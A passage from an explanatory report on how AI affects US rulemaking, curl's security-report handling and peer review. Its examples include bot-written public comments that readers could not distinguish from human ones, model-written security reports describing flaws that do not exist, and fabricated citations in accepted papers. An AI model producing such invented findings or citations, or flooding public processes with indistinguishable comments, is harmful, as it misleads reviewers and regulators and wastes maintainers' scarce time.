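Aida expects that heavy use of AI tools such as Gemini to write rules could go completely unnoticed, and that readers might even take the extra detail in a machine-written notice as a sign of care. She proposes requiring agencies to disclose when they use AI in notice and comment, and perhaps which models and prompts they use. Commenters would then know which documents' references to check more closely, though disclosure alone would not correct any errors.

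### How long a commenter has

The APA sets no minimum length for a comment period. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days, and under a 1993 executive order the period should be at least 60 days in most cases.

If a proposed rule has 300 references, one person spending three minutes on each can find out whether they all exist in about 15 hours, which is feasible even in a 30-day comment period. Checking whether each source supports the sentence that cites it might take an hour per reference. That would be 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work, which is nearly all of a 60-day period. Rerunning the agency's cost estimates would take even longer and might require data that the agency has not published. A commenter who has a job and only a month to respond will probably check whether the references exist, read a few of the sources, and trust the rest.

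Commenters can divide the work, but few people can judge a rule on pipeline pressure, and they often work for the same companies, unions and safety organisations. If the department published ten such rules at once, each would get less of their attention. A model could help a small organisation find the relevant pages of a long proposal, but the organisation would also have to check the model's output.

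Agencies can issue some rules without public comment. Besides grants, the APA exempts contracts, military and foreign affairs, statements of policy, and rules that only interpret existing law. An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause", when asking for comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Congress intended this exception for cases like emergencies, but in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use it to repeal regulations that they consider unlawful. People can still challenge such a repeal in court, but as in the HHS case, they would not see the agency's evidence until after the decision.

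### When a model reads the comments

Even if a commenter finds an error in time, someone at the agency still has to understand the comment. A popular or controversial proposal can attract many thousands of comments, and agencies have started to use AI to sort them. The EPA, for example, has announced plans to do this and says people will still supervise the process.

There is a good practical argument for using language models to sort public comments. Sorting them by hand is tedious, and if a model did it, officials would have more time to consider the substance of the objections and might answer more comments individually. Aida presents this as the familiar case for AI in rulemaking, and notes that academics had criticised the procedure as slow and burdensome for years before language models arrived. Ascher thinks models could summarise comments and pick out the important arguments on each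 side, as diligent junior staff would.

The law seems to allow agencies to use AI to summarize public comments. Agencies have broad discretion in handling comments, and senior officials have always relied on staff summaries. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has indicated that an agency may breach its duty to consider comments if it relies on "severely skewed" summaries. This implies that a fair summary is acceptable, and it is not obvious why one written by a model would be less acceptable legally than one written by an employee.

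The main legal objection is that a model would be considering the comments instead of the agency. The APA lets an agency act only after it considers public comments, and courts expect the agency to work through the problem and give its own reasons. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that approves a model's answers with almost no review has not done this. DOGE's proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated plan to repeal a rule, and 0.01 seconds of review per comment. At that rate, 100,000 comments would take about 17 minutes. Ascher and Lewis concede that this extreme version may never happen and that serious human involvement would change their analysis.

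Aida adds that someone who has to defend a rule against a good objection may discover while writing that the objection is right. An employee told to rebut a comment may develop doubts and pass them on. An official who prompts a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments" is less likely to meet resistance, and can get a polite, detailed rebuttal of a comment that no one at the agency has read. The commenter would have trouble telling this from a real answer.

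Critics of the existing procedure can reply that officials already ignore comments they dislike, and that a model with a neutral prompt might treat an unwelcome comment more fairly than the person who wrote the rule. Neither side has much evidence. Courts are also unlikely to settle the matter by disqualifying an official for having a closed mind, because the standard for doing so is so demanding that, as far as Ascher and Lewis know, nobody has ever met it.

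It is easier to test whether a model's summaries are good enough than whether an official has an open mind. Ascher suggests two ways to test the summaries. An agency could have a model summarise the comments on an old rule and compare the result with its staff's original analysis. Or staff could pick out some comments on a new proposal that they consider significant and check whether the model's summary includes them.

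A court can strike down a rule because the agency failed to answer a single significant comment, so a model that is 95% accurate on average may still not be accurate enough. Suppose a proposal draws 40 significant comments, and the model has a 5% chance of leaving out each one. If the omissions are independent, the chance that it leaves out at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A check of 20 of these comments would find no omissions 36% of the time. Not every omission would invalidate a rule, since someone would have to sue and persuade a judge that the missing point was important. Human readers miss comments too, and an agency should compare the model with them rather than with perfection. Ascher concludes that if an agency cannot verify the summaries without redoing the work, it may be better not to use them.

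### When models write the comments

A thousand identical comments on a proposed rule should count for no more than one, because rulemaking is not a vote. When a campaign sends thousands of copies of a form letter, agency staff can group them with simple software and read one. The copies are harder to group if the campaign uses a language model to word each one differently.

Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed in 2019 that this was already possible. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes how he used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. He submitted them through the federal government's website, where they made up just over half of the 1,810 comments received, and later withdrew them. People who tried to tell his comments from human ones did about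 as well as guessing. People have not become better at spotting AI-generated text since then, although the models have improved enormously.

Comments like these make real corrections harder to find. One person would need about 42 working weeks to read 20,000 comments at five minutes each, and the one that identifies a fabricated study could be anywhere among them. AI-written comments can also contain fabricated citations, which the agency may repeat in its final rule if it does not check them.

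The obvious response is for the agency to use a model to read comments written by other models. Aida worries that public comment could then become a pretence, with no person involved. Staff could prevent this by reading the comments that the model marks as significant, but a commenter could make a weak point look like a technical objection so that the model marks it. An agency could instead give priority to organisations it already knows. That would keep the workload down, but it would miss unknown readers who have checked the footnotes.

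## The curl project: security reports written with AI

The maintainers of curl, a free program for moving data across the internet, have already received a flood of security reports written by AI models and kept a count of them. US agencies are still preparing for a similar flood of AI-written comments.

Most people use curl without knowing it, because phones, cars, televisions and game consoles all contain it. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still works on it full time. He writes in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, so a serious flaw could affect nearly everyone who owns a device.

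Outsiders use AI models to write security reports that curl's maintainers have to check, and the maintainers use models to look for mistakes in their own code. Sometimes the two uses overlap, as in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic scanned curl at the maintainers' request and sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg went through these in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm, and the maintainers spend much of their time telling vulnerabilities apart from bugs that only make the program misbehave.

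### How a bug bounty works

curl started its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website that handles security reports for many organisations. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes what happened to a report:

1. An outsider described the suspected flaw on HackerOne, where only that person and curl's security team of seven maintainers could read it. Someone on the team usually replied within an hour.
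2. Several members of the team examined the claim, ran any example code and questioned the reporter. This triage took between a few hours and several days. The team closed most reports as wrong and moved ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker.
3. If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on its severity (low, medium, high or critical) and wrote a fix. Fixes for low and medium flaws went into the public code straight away, with no mention of security. The team held back fixes for worse flaws until about 48 hours before the next release.
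4. The team wrote an advisory explaining the flaw and which versions had it, and assigned a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared worldwide catalogue.
5. About a week before the release, the team warned the makers of open-source operating systems. On release day it published the fix, the advisory and the original report.
6. The reporter claimed a reward from a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty.

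The reward was roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. The only penalty for sending a wrong report was losing some reputation points on HackerOne.

The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards before it closed in January 2026, according to Stenberg in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Figures he published earlier cover the first five and a half years. Of 477 reports, 73 (15%) were vulnerabilities, 92 (19%) were ordinary bugs, and 311 (65%) were neither. Anyone could take part, but only 27 people received a reward in that period, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, earned 25 of the 69 payments.

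The 65% did little harm at the time because the team could dismiss a typical bad report in minutes. Stenberg was more concerned about bad reports that looked good, because a long, well-argued report takes more work to refute, whether a person or a model wrote it. He warned that too many such reports could halt other work on the project.

### The flood of invented reports

By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's security reports to curl had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. About 20% were what Stenberg called "AI slop", model-generated text describing flaws that didn't exist. He published a list of 21 such reports, with titles that sound much like those of real ones, such as "HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit".

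Three or four members of the team spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on every report, so a single made-up report could take from an hour and a half to twelve hours of work. Some of Stenberg's colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all their time for the week. The team had just received eight such reports in seven days.

Obvious slop explains only part of the fall in the confirmed rate. Among the 80% of reports that Stenberg did not recognise as slop, only about 6% described genuine vulnerabilities, compared with 15% in earlier years. Stenberg suspected that many of these reporters had also relied on misleading AI output but hid this better. He also suggested that researchers might have found most of the easy flaws during the bounty's first five years, which would have lowered the rate even without AI.

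Meanwhile, other people were using AI to find real problems in curl. In October 2025 the maintainers finished reviewing 809 possible issues from two AI scanning tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real problems, which they fixed, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. By mid-December three vulnerabilities were awaiting publication with the next release, all found with the help of AI tools, according to *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025). A week later, the team had received twelve more reports through HackerOne and confirmed none of them, though good reports had arrived by other routes (Stenberg, 2025, *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*). The people running the scanners dealt with the maintainers directly and kept working with them afterwards, whereas many of the bounty reporters had apparently just pasted in a model's output.

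Stenberg decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because handling international payments would be a burden and partly because a fee would deter people with real findings. Banning bad reporters did not help, since they could open new accounts. The project ended its bounty on January 31, 2026. It also left HackerOne for the private reporting system on GitHub, which hosts its code, but found this inadequate and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again*.

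Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but HackerOne's figures fit this explanation poorly. Over the previous year, curl's volume of reports had risen sharply, while other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen little change or a slight decline. Something else must have drawn the bad reports to curl in particular, and he acknowledged that he did not know what.

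### Better reports and more work

From March 2026, reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed had recovered to 15–16%, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*. The share that described an ordinary bug had also risen considerably. Almost every report showed signs of AI, but made-up flaws were no longer a problem.

Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were guessing for money, but it can't be the whole explanation, because then the number of reports should have fallen. Models had also become much better at finding vulnerabilities. The best result on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic sells such models, but maintainers elsewhere noticed the change too. When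 Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby, said they were seeing the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and people with a flood of reports were probably more likely to answer, but the end of curl's bounty would not explain a trend in other projects.

Good reports were in some ways harder for the maintainers to deal with than bad ones, because after confirming a real flaw the team also has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared, write the advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If each took as long to assess as the bad reports of 2025, the team would spend between 10 and 84 hours a week on assessment alone.

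Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He wanted companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers but did not expect them to. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities, already a record for the project, were waiting for the next release. By June 12 there were eighteen, according to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

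The maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, except from customers with paid support contracts. They called this the "summer of bliss". The pause was risky because curl is so widely used and attackers, who have the same models, could keep looking for flaws. The body that oversees CVE numbers also told the project that its rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg considered the risk minimal and wrote afterwards that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long time. Nobody needed an emergency CVE number, and the maintainers caught up on other work and felt much better. He acknowledged that they did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything, but said he would be surprised if they had.

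On September 15, six weeks after the pause, Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, a tool that Anthropic had not yet launched publicly. When someone used curl to upload a file to a malicious server, the server could interrupt the transfer so that curl kept using memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and possibly make the user's computer run its code. Running code this way required an upload of roughly the right size and detailed knowledge of the user's system, so an attempt would most likely only crash the program. The team rated the flaw's severity as high rather than critical.

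The team confirmed this report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to October 14. The release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities, making the total a quarter of what the bounty had found in nearly seven years. The team could still respond quickly to a serious flaw once somebody had recognised it as serious. But if Tong had found the flaw on July 1, her report would have had to wait a month.

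### Moving minor reports into the open

On October 26, 2026, curl changed its procedure so that the public could help. Reporters now post suspected flaws of low or medium severity on GitHub, where anyone can read them and comment. Reports of high or critical flaws stay private on HackerOne, and reporters who are unsure of the severity can start there and ask. More than 90% of reports in recent years were quickly recognisable as below high severity, so the change makes most of the work public.

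In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains the labels that the maintainers put on each public report:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| vuln:ASSESS | Nobody has decided yet whether this is a vulnerability, and anyone can offer an opinion |
| vuln:NONE | Not a vulnerability, or too slight to count as one; the team treats it as an ordinary bug |
| vuln:LOW | Confirmed vulnerability of low severity |
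| vuln:MEDIUM | Confirmed vulnerability of medium severity |

The maintainers decide on the label but will reconsider if given a convincing reason. They also draft the advisories in public. The CVE entry appears only when the release containing the fix comes out, which may be several weeks later.

The main reason for the policy was exhaustion, and Stenberg describes the policy as a way for the project to survive. He accepts that each report will need as much work as before, but hopes to spread that work over more people. He also hopes for better fixes. Whenever curl announced a fix, researchers would use their models to check it for similar mistakes nearby or anything it had missed. If they can see the discussion earlier, they can do this before the release. The project couldn't just ignore minor flaws, because a reporter can appeal to the CVE program and get someone else to issue the CVE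 number.

The drawback is that attackers can read the reports too. Under the old procedure, fixes for minor flaws already went straight into the public code, but attackers had to work out for themselves which changes concerned security. Now they get an explanation, often with working example code. A new version of curl normally comes out every eight weeks, so a flaw posted just after a release could be public for about two months before most users can install the fix, and many will install it later still. Stenberg calls this unfortunate and unavoidable, but considers it tolerable because flaws below high severity are hard to exploit or do limited damage.

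That reasoning fails if someone posts a serious flaw thinking it is minor. Stenberg says that reporters basically never understate a problem. The first large batch of reports under the new policy supports his claim, because the maintainers lowered every severity rating they changed.

Outsiders have shown little sign so far of sharing the work. In his account of that batch, Stenberg credits curl's maintainers with the initial verdicts and ends by asking readers to comment on open reports, propose fixes and review advisories. He gives no example of an outsider changing a verdict. This was only weeks after the policy began, and people may need time to learn how to help. But judging a report requires knowing curl's code and the network protocols it uses, and someone with those skills may prefer to look for a new flaw and be named in the advisory rather than check someone else's report.

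### Forty-five claims from OSS Scanner

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner as a public service on October 8, 2026. It scans important open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up, and sends the maintainers the results without human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that already keep up with serious reports. One of curl's maintainers enrolled the project at the end of October.

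The results arrived on November 5, in an email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one as medium and 44 as low, and had found 23 ordinary bugs besides. Stenberg posted the 45 on GitHub over several days to soften the effect on the team, and the maintainers then judged each of them:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one that the scanner had rated medium.
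- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was the reverse of the truth. Its author, the model, had mistaken correct code for a flaw and suggested a replacement that would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

The confirmed rate was 11%, below the 15–16% of the spring. But the maintainers had meanwhile become stricter about what counted as a low-severity vulnerability, because they were tired of reports about sequences of options that nobody would ever use. Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities in April. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to something worth fixing. The corresponding figure for the 2025 findings from ZeroPath and Aisle was about 15%, but the comparison is rough because those were different tools and may have listed weaker suspicions on purpose.

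When Stenberg wrote up the results, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed and nobody had analysed the 23 extra ones. Many reports suggested a fix, and a few of these fixes were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a very long report and write the fix themselves. Few of the bugs had affected users. Most were theoretical, and Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

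The one reversed claim shows why a person still has to check the rest. A project that automatically installed all of the scanner's suggested fixes would have gained at most 41 improvements and introduced one new security hole. The 41 improvements were minor, and curl might still have been better off overall, but the maintainers could not have known this without examining the suggestions, and a new hole could be serious.

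An earlier scan had produced a similar result on a smaller scale. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company initially gave it only to selected organisations. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report on May 6. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that, after several hours of work, the security team agreed with one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour already covered by warnings in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also included good explanations of about twenty bugs that were not listed as vulnerabilities.

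| Source of the claims | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports, April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 73 (15%) | 92 (19%) | 311 (65%) |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

(One of the 477 was still undecided when Stenberg published the figures.)

One scan of curl was too little evidence for Stenberg's conclusion that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. Three other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl in under a year, so the easier bugs were gone before Mythos searched the code. Stenberg did acknowledge that Mythos might do better on other projects.

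The May scan also shows that a clean result proves little. According to its report, the scan covered the HTTP/2 code and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, the family of flaws that includes Heartbleed. Tong's flaw, which came to light four months later, was a memory-safety vulnerability in how curl handles HTTP/2. Unless a change after May introduced it, the May scan covered the faulty code and missed the flaw.

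### Deciding what counts as a vulnerability

AI models have made one part of triage much easier. A good report used to need example code that triggers the flaw, which was hard to write. Now a reporter can generate that code with a prompt or two, and a maintainer can run it to check whether the program behaves as the report claims.

Whether the behaviour matters is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on what curl has promised its users. Its disclosure policy lists many problems that the team normally refuses to treat as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks, most crashes that a malicious server can cause, and anything that happens only when a programmer uses curl in a way the documentation forbids. Another project could reasonably classify these problems differently. Stenberg finds that models are still bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is,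 and says that human reporters are too.

One disagreement of this kind lasted more than four months. A reporter found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate if the user typed an internet address whose name began with a stray dot. The usual address lookup system rejects such names, so an attacker would also need other access to the victim's computer. The maintainers fixed the bug on December 8, 2025, but declined to call it a vulnerability. In February 2026 the reporter appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times, received much the same answer each time, and agreed with the project on June 24.

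By then only the label was still in dispute, but the label has consequences outside the project. When curl publishes a CVE, security teams all over the world have to check whether they are affected and install an update. Stenberg argues that the maintainers should not create this work for a flaw that will never hurt anyone. The reporter has less reason to consider that work, and may want the credit.

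### The same bottleneck at 680 other projects

curl could be a special case, since few programs have had so much testing. Anthropic publishes figures for a much larger group. Its models have searched open-source software for vulnerabilities since November 2025, and six outside security firms check some of the findings before anyone sends them to the maintainers. By November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic, the numbers were:

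| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by the security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and the maintainers had fixed about 12% of the findings they received. Anthropic says that human review is the bottleneck, and that some confirmed findings remain unreported because nobody has had the capacity to report them. In early October it had counted over 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. If it counted the same way both times, the number of candidates grew by nearly 9,000 in a month, while the firms reviewed a few hundred.

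Fixes take time, so the 12% will rise, and some maintainers may have fixed something without telling Anthropic. The table also isn't a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without review by the firms, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this. The maintainers had to check those findings themselves.

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, while curl's maintainers confirmed 11% of the November batch. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of "confirmed". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that its figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it should be compared with the 91% of curl's batch that pointed to something real. The firms also reviewed the more serious candidates first, whereas curl's batch contained hardly anything serious. Readers who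 saw only the 94% would expect nearly all of these reports to describe flaws that matter to users, but most of the reports to curl did not.

The technology news site TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, after its models had found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month, faster than they could be patched. The grants will support fixing flaws in widely used projects and automating more of the work. The credits presumably pay for running models, not for maintainers' time, so how much they help will depend on how much of the judging and fixing a model can do.

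In 2019, a project like curl mostly needed people to find its flaws, and paid them for it. Curl received about six reports a month, of which one was a real vulnerability, and usually decided on each within 36 hours. AI models have since made it easy for anyone to find flaws. But the number of people who know the code well enough to judge a report and write a safe fix has not grown, and a handful of them still have to review nearly all of curl's reports.

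The findings still have some value. Some curl users would prefer that the maintainers ignore anything produced with the help of AI. Stenberg replies that a real vulnerability is just as dangerous when AI helped find it, and that an attacker could find it with the same tools.

### Code written with AI

Outsiders also use AI to write code that they offer to open-source projects. Some projects have complained of receiving large numbers of poor pull requests, as these proposed changes are known. In January 2026, when invented security reports were overwhelming curl, Stenberg wrote that pull requests had not been a problem there.

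He thinks the difference is automatic testing. Each pull request to curl goes through about 200 automated jobs, which build the program in various ways, run its tests and scan it for common mistakes. The maintainers don't have to spend time on a change until it passes. These jobs can't check a written claim that curl has a flaw, so a person has to read it. This suggests that a project can accept far more AI-written material when software can reject the worst of it, although curl is only one project and has unusually thorough tests.

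The tests catch only what someone thought to test for. To find other mistakes, curl's maintainers have added AI reviewers, which comment on pull requests before anyone merges them. Stenberg began trying two of them on his own changes in December 2025. By May 2026 the project was using GitHub's Copilot and Augment Code. Stenberg wrote that they regularly pointed out problems, which the maintainers then fixed, and that the code would be worse without them. People still review the changes.

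This judgement deserves some weight because it comes from an experienced maintainer who is often critical of AI companies, but it isn't a measurement. He doesn't say how many of the comments were right or how many mistakes both the AI and the human reviewers missed. The second number would be hard to obtain, because a mistake that every reviewer missed can stay unknown for years, as Heartbleed did.

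## Fabricated citations that passed peer review

In January 2026, GPTZero published a list of 100 fabricated citations in 53 research papers (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had accepted all 53 for its December 2025 meeting after three to five expert reviewers read each one.

In peer review, researchers judge each other's work before a journal or conference publishes it. At a typical AI conference, the organisers send each paper to several volunteers from the same field, who write comments and give scores. The authors reply, and a more senior researcher, called an area chair, recommends whether to accept the paper. The organisers can also reject a paper for breaking the rules, whatever its scores. This is called desk rejection.

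This is not public review, because the organisers choose the reviewers. But outsiders can often take part as well:

- **Before review.** Many researchers post a preprint, a version that nobody has reviewed yet, on an archive such as arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) or bioRxiv (biology). Anyone can read it and write to the authors.
- **During review.** ICLR, another large AI conference, publishes its submissions and their reviews on a website called OpenReview, where members of the public can add comments before the organisers decide.
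- **After publication.** On the website PubPeer, anyone can criticise a published paper, anonymously if they like. Readers can also ask the journal to correct or retract it.

### Why the reviewers missed them

NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 to flag fabricated references, according to Goldman's *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026). But reviewers have little time for this. ICLR gave each reviewer five papers and two weeks to review them, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). If each paper has 39 references, the median at three large conferences on language processing, looking up all 195 at three minutes each would take nearly ten hours.

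In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) found that 49 of the 53 NeurIPS papers had only one or two fabricated citations on GPTZero's list. Checking a sample of references is therefore less likely to expose a fake in these papers than it would have been in South Africa's AI policy, which had at least six. If one of a paper's 39 references is fake, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 26% chance of picking it.

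GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Its software searched for each reference on the web and in academic databases, and an employee checked the ones it flagged. GPTZero sells this software, so it benefits from finding many fakes. However, it published every citation on the list and explained what was wrong with it, and anyone can repeat the searches.

GPTZero's count of 53 affected papers is best treated as a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, ran their own checking tool on papers from the same conference and found at least two likely fabrications in roughly one paper in twenty, or about 260 papers. They counted only citations to works that don't exist or citations with substantially wrong author lists, and ignored errors such as a wrong year. But these are only likely fabrications, and the tool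 wrongly flagged many real references in an outside test, so 260 may be too high.

### References with working links

Ansari sorted GPTZero's 100 citations by their most obvious fault:

| Main fault | Citations |
|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 |
| Real and invented details mixed together | 27 |
| A working link or code that leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Placeholders that nobody filled in | 2 |
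| A plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 |

Ansari also recorded a second fault for each citation, which in 29 more cases was a link or code belonging to another paper. By this count, a reviewer who checked only that the link led to a real paper might have accepted about a third of the fakes.

One NeurIPS paper cites "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with five named authors and an arXiv code that leads to a paper with a different title and different authors. Another reference credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with a paper called "DeepFM". That title belongs to a real paper, but the authors, year and conference belong to a different one. A search would find the title, and someone who knew the field would recognise the names, so a reader has to check that all the details belong to the same paper to find the error.

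Ansari reports that all 100 citations combined at least two kinds of fault, and argues that this is why reviewers miss them. Ansari's method gave every citation two labels, so the 100% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewers also missed references to work by "Firstname Lastname and Others" and by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Those names would not fool anyone who read them, so most reviewers probably never read the reference lists closely.

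### Estimating how many there are

The largest study covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, from 2020 to 2025. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took the papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (mainly social science and law) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They proceeded as follows:

1. They extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of them.
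2. They used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works and to repair badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
4. They compared the share that was still unmatched with the share from before language models came into wide use.

The last step is necessary because some real references never match. The journal may be obscure, or the software may have garbled the title. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline and attributed the later increase to language models.

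Suppose an archive receives a million references a month. If 0.5% had no match before 2023 and 0.8% have none now, unmatched references have risen from 5,000 to 8,000 a month. The method estimates that 3,000 are fabricated, but it cannot identify which of the 8,000 they are. Nobody has confirmed these fabrications individually, whereas GPTZero confirmed each of its 100.

For August 2025, the researchers estimated:

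| Archive | Share of references fabricated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trend continued until December, they estimated the total for 2025 at 146,932. Nearly two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample of papers and scaled up the result.

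The estimate would be too high if ordinary matching failures also became more common after 2022, for example because authors began citing more obscure sources. But papers with more signs of AI-written text also had more unmatched references, which supports the researchers' explanation. They think the true number is higher, partly because they looked only for invented titles. A reference with a real title but invented authors, like several on GPTZero's list, would normally count as a match.

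Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second audit, limited to biomedical papers, as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

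Both audits found that the problem is growing quickly, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many for PubMed Central in a single month. Most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. As Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. It counted a reference as fabricated if that identifier led to a different work and the title could not be found anywhere. It therefore left out fake references with no identifier. Practical Neurology noted that the team estimated how many of its findings were correct but not how many fakes it had missed.

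A third study, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), has a smaller scope, but the researchers confirmed its cases by hand. They examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing, and found 20 papers with fabricated citations in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, 3.7% of papers were affected.

### What moderators, readers and commenters caught

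Preprints and public comments give outsiders a chance to catch fabricated citations early. The evidence on how often they do is indirect.

arXiv's moderators screen papers before posting them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and found that references in these were 4.5 times as likely to be fabricated as references in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of fabricated citations got through. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they were probably rejecting careless papers for other reasons and stopping some fakes by accident.

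In December 2025 GPTZero scanned 300 ICLR submissions and confirmed fabricated citations in 50 of them, as Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*. Most of the reviewers missed them. But only four of the 50 papers had an average rating of 6 or more out of 10, so ICLR would probably have rejected most of them. This may partly explain why GPTZero found fabricated citations in 17% of the ICLR submissions and only 1.1% of the accepted NeurIPS papers, although GPTZero does not say how it chose the 300 submissions.

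Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained. Authors, preprint readers, reviewers and editors had together removed about 15%, and some of those may have been cut in ordinary rewriting. Preprint readers can therefore have caught only a small share of the fabricated citations in these papers. The 15% figure excludes papers that journals rejected, so it may understate what reviewers and editors caught.

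One of the 100 fake citations GPTZero listed had probably been public for about a year by then. A NeurIPS paper on mapping a space from camera images cites "Neuralrgb-d", which doesn't exist. Ansari found the same reference in a preprint from December 2024 and suggested that a model had learned it from there. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper have nearly the same title, so they are more likely to be two versions of one paper. Later versions of the preprint corrected the reference, but it isn't clear when, or whether a reader had pointed it out.

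ICLR would have been a good test of public comments, but a security breach cut it short. In November 2025 someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to obtain the names of anonymous reviewers, then posted them in comments on 600 papers. ICLR froze public comments on November 28. GPTZero said nobody had previously reported the 50 fakes it found, but commenters may have caught others. None of these studies counted the fakes that commenters found on ICLR or PubPeer, so the commenters' detection rate is unknown.

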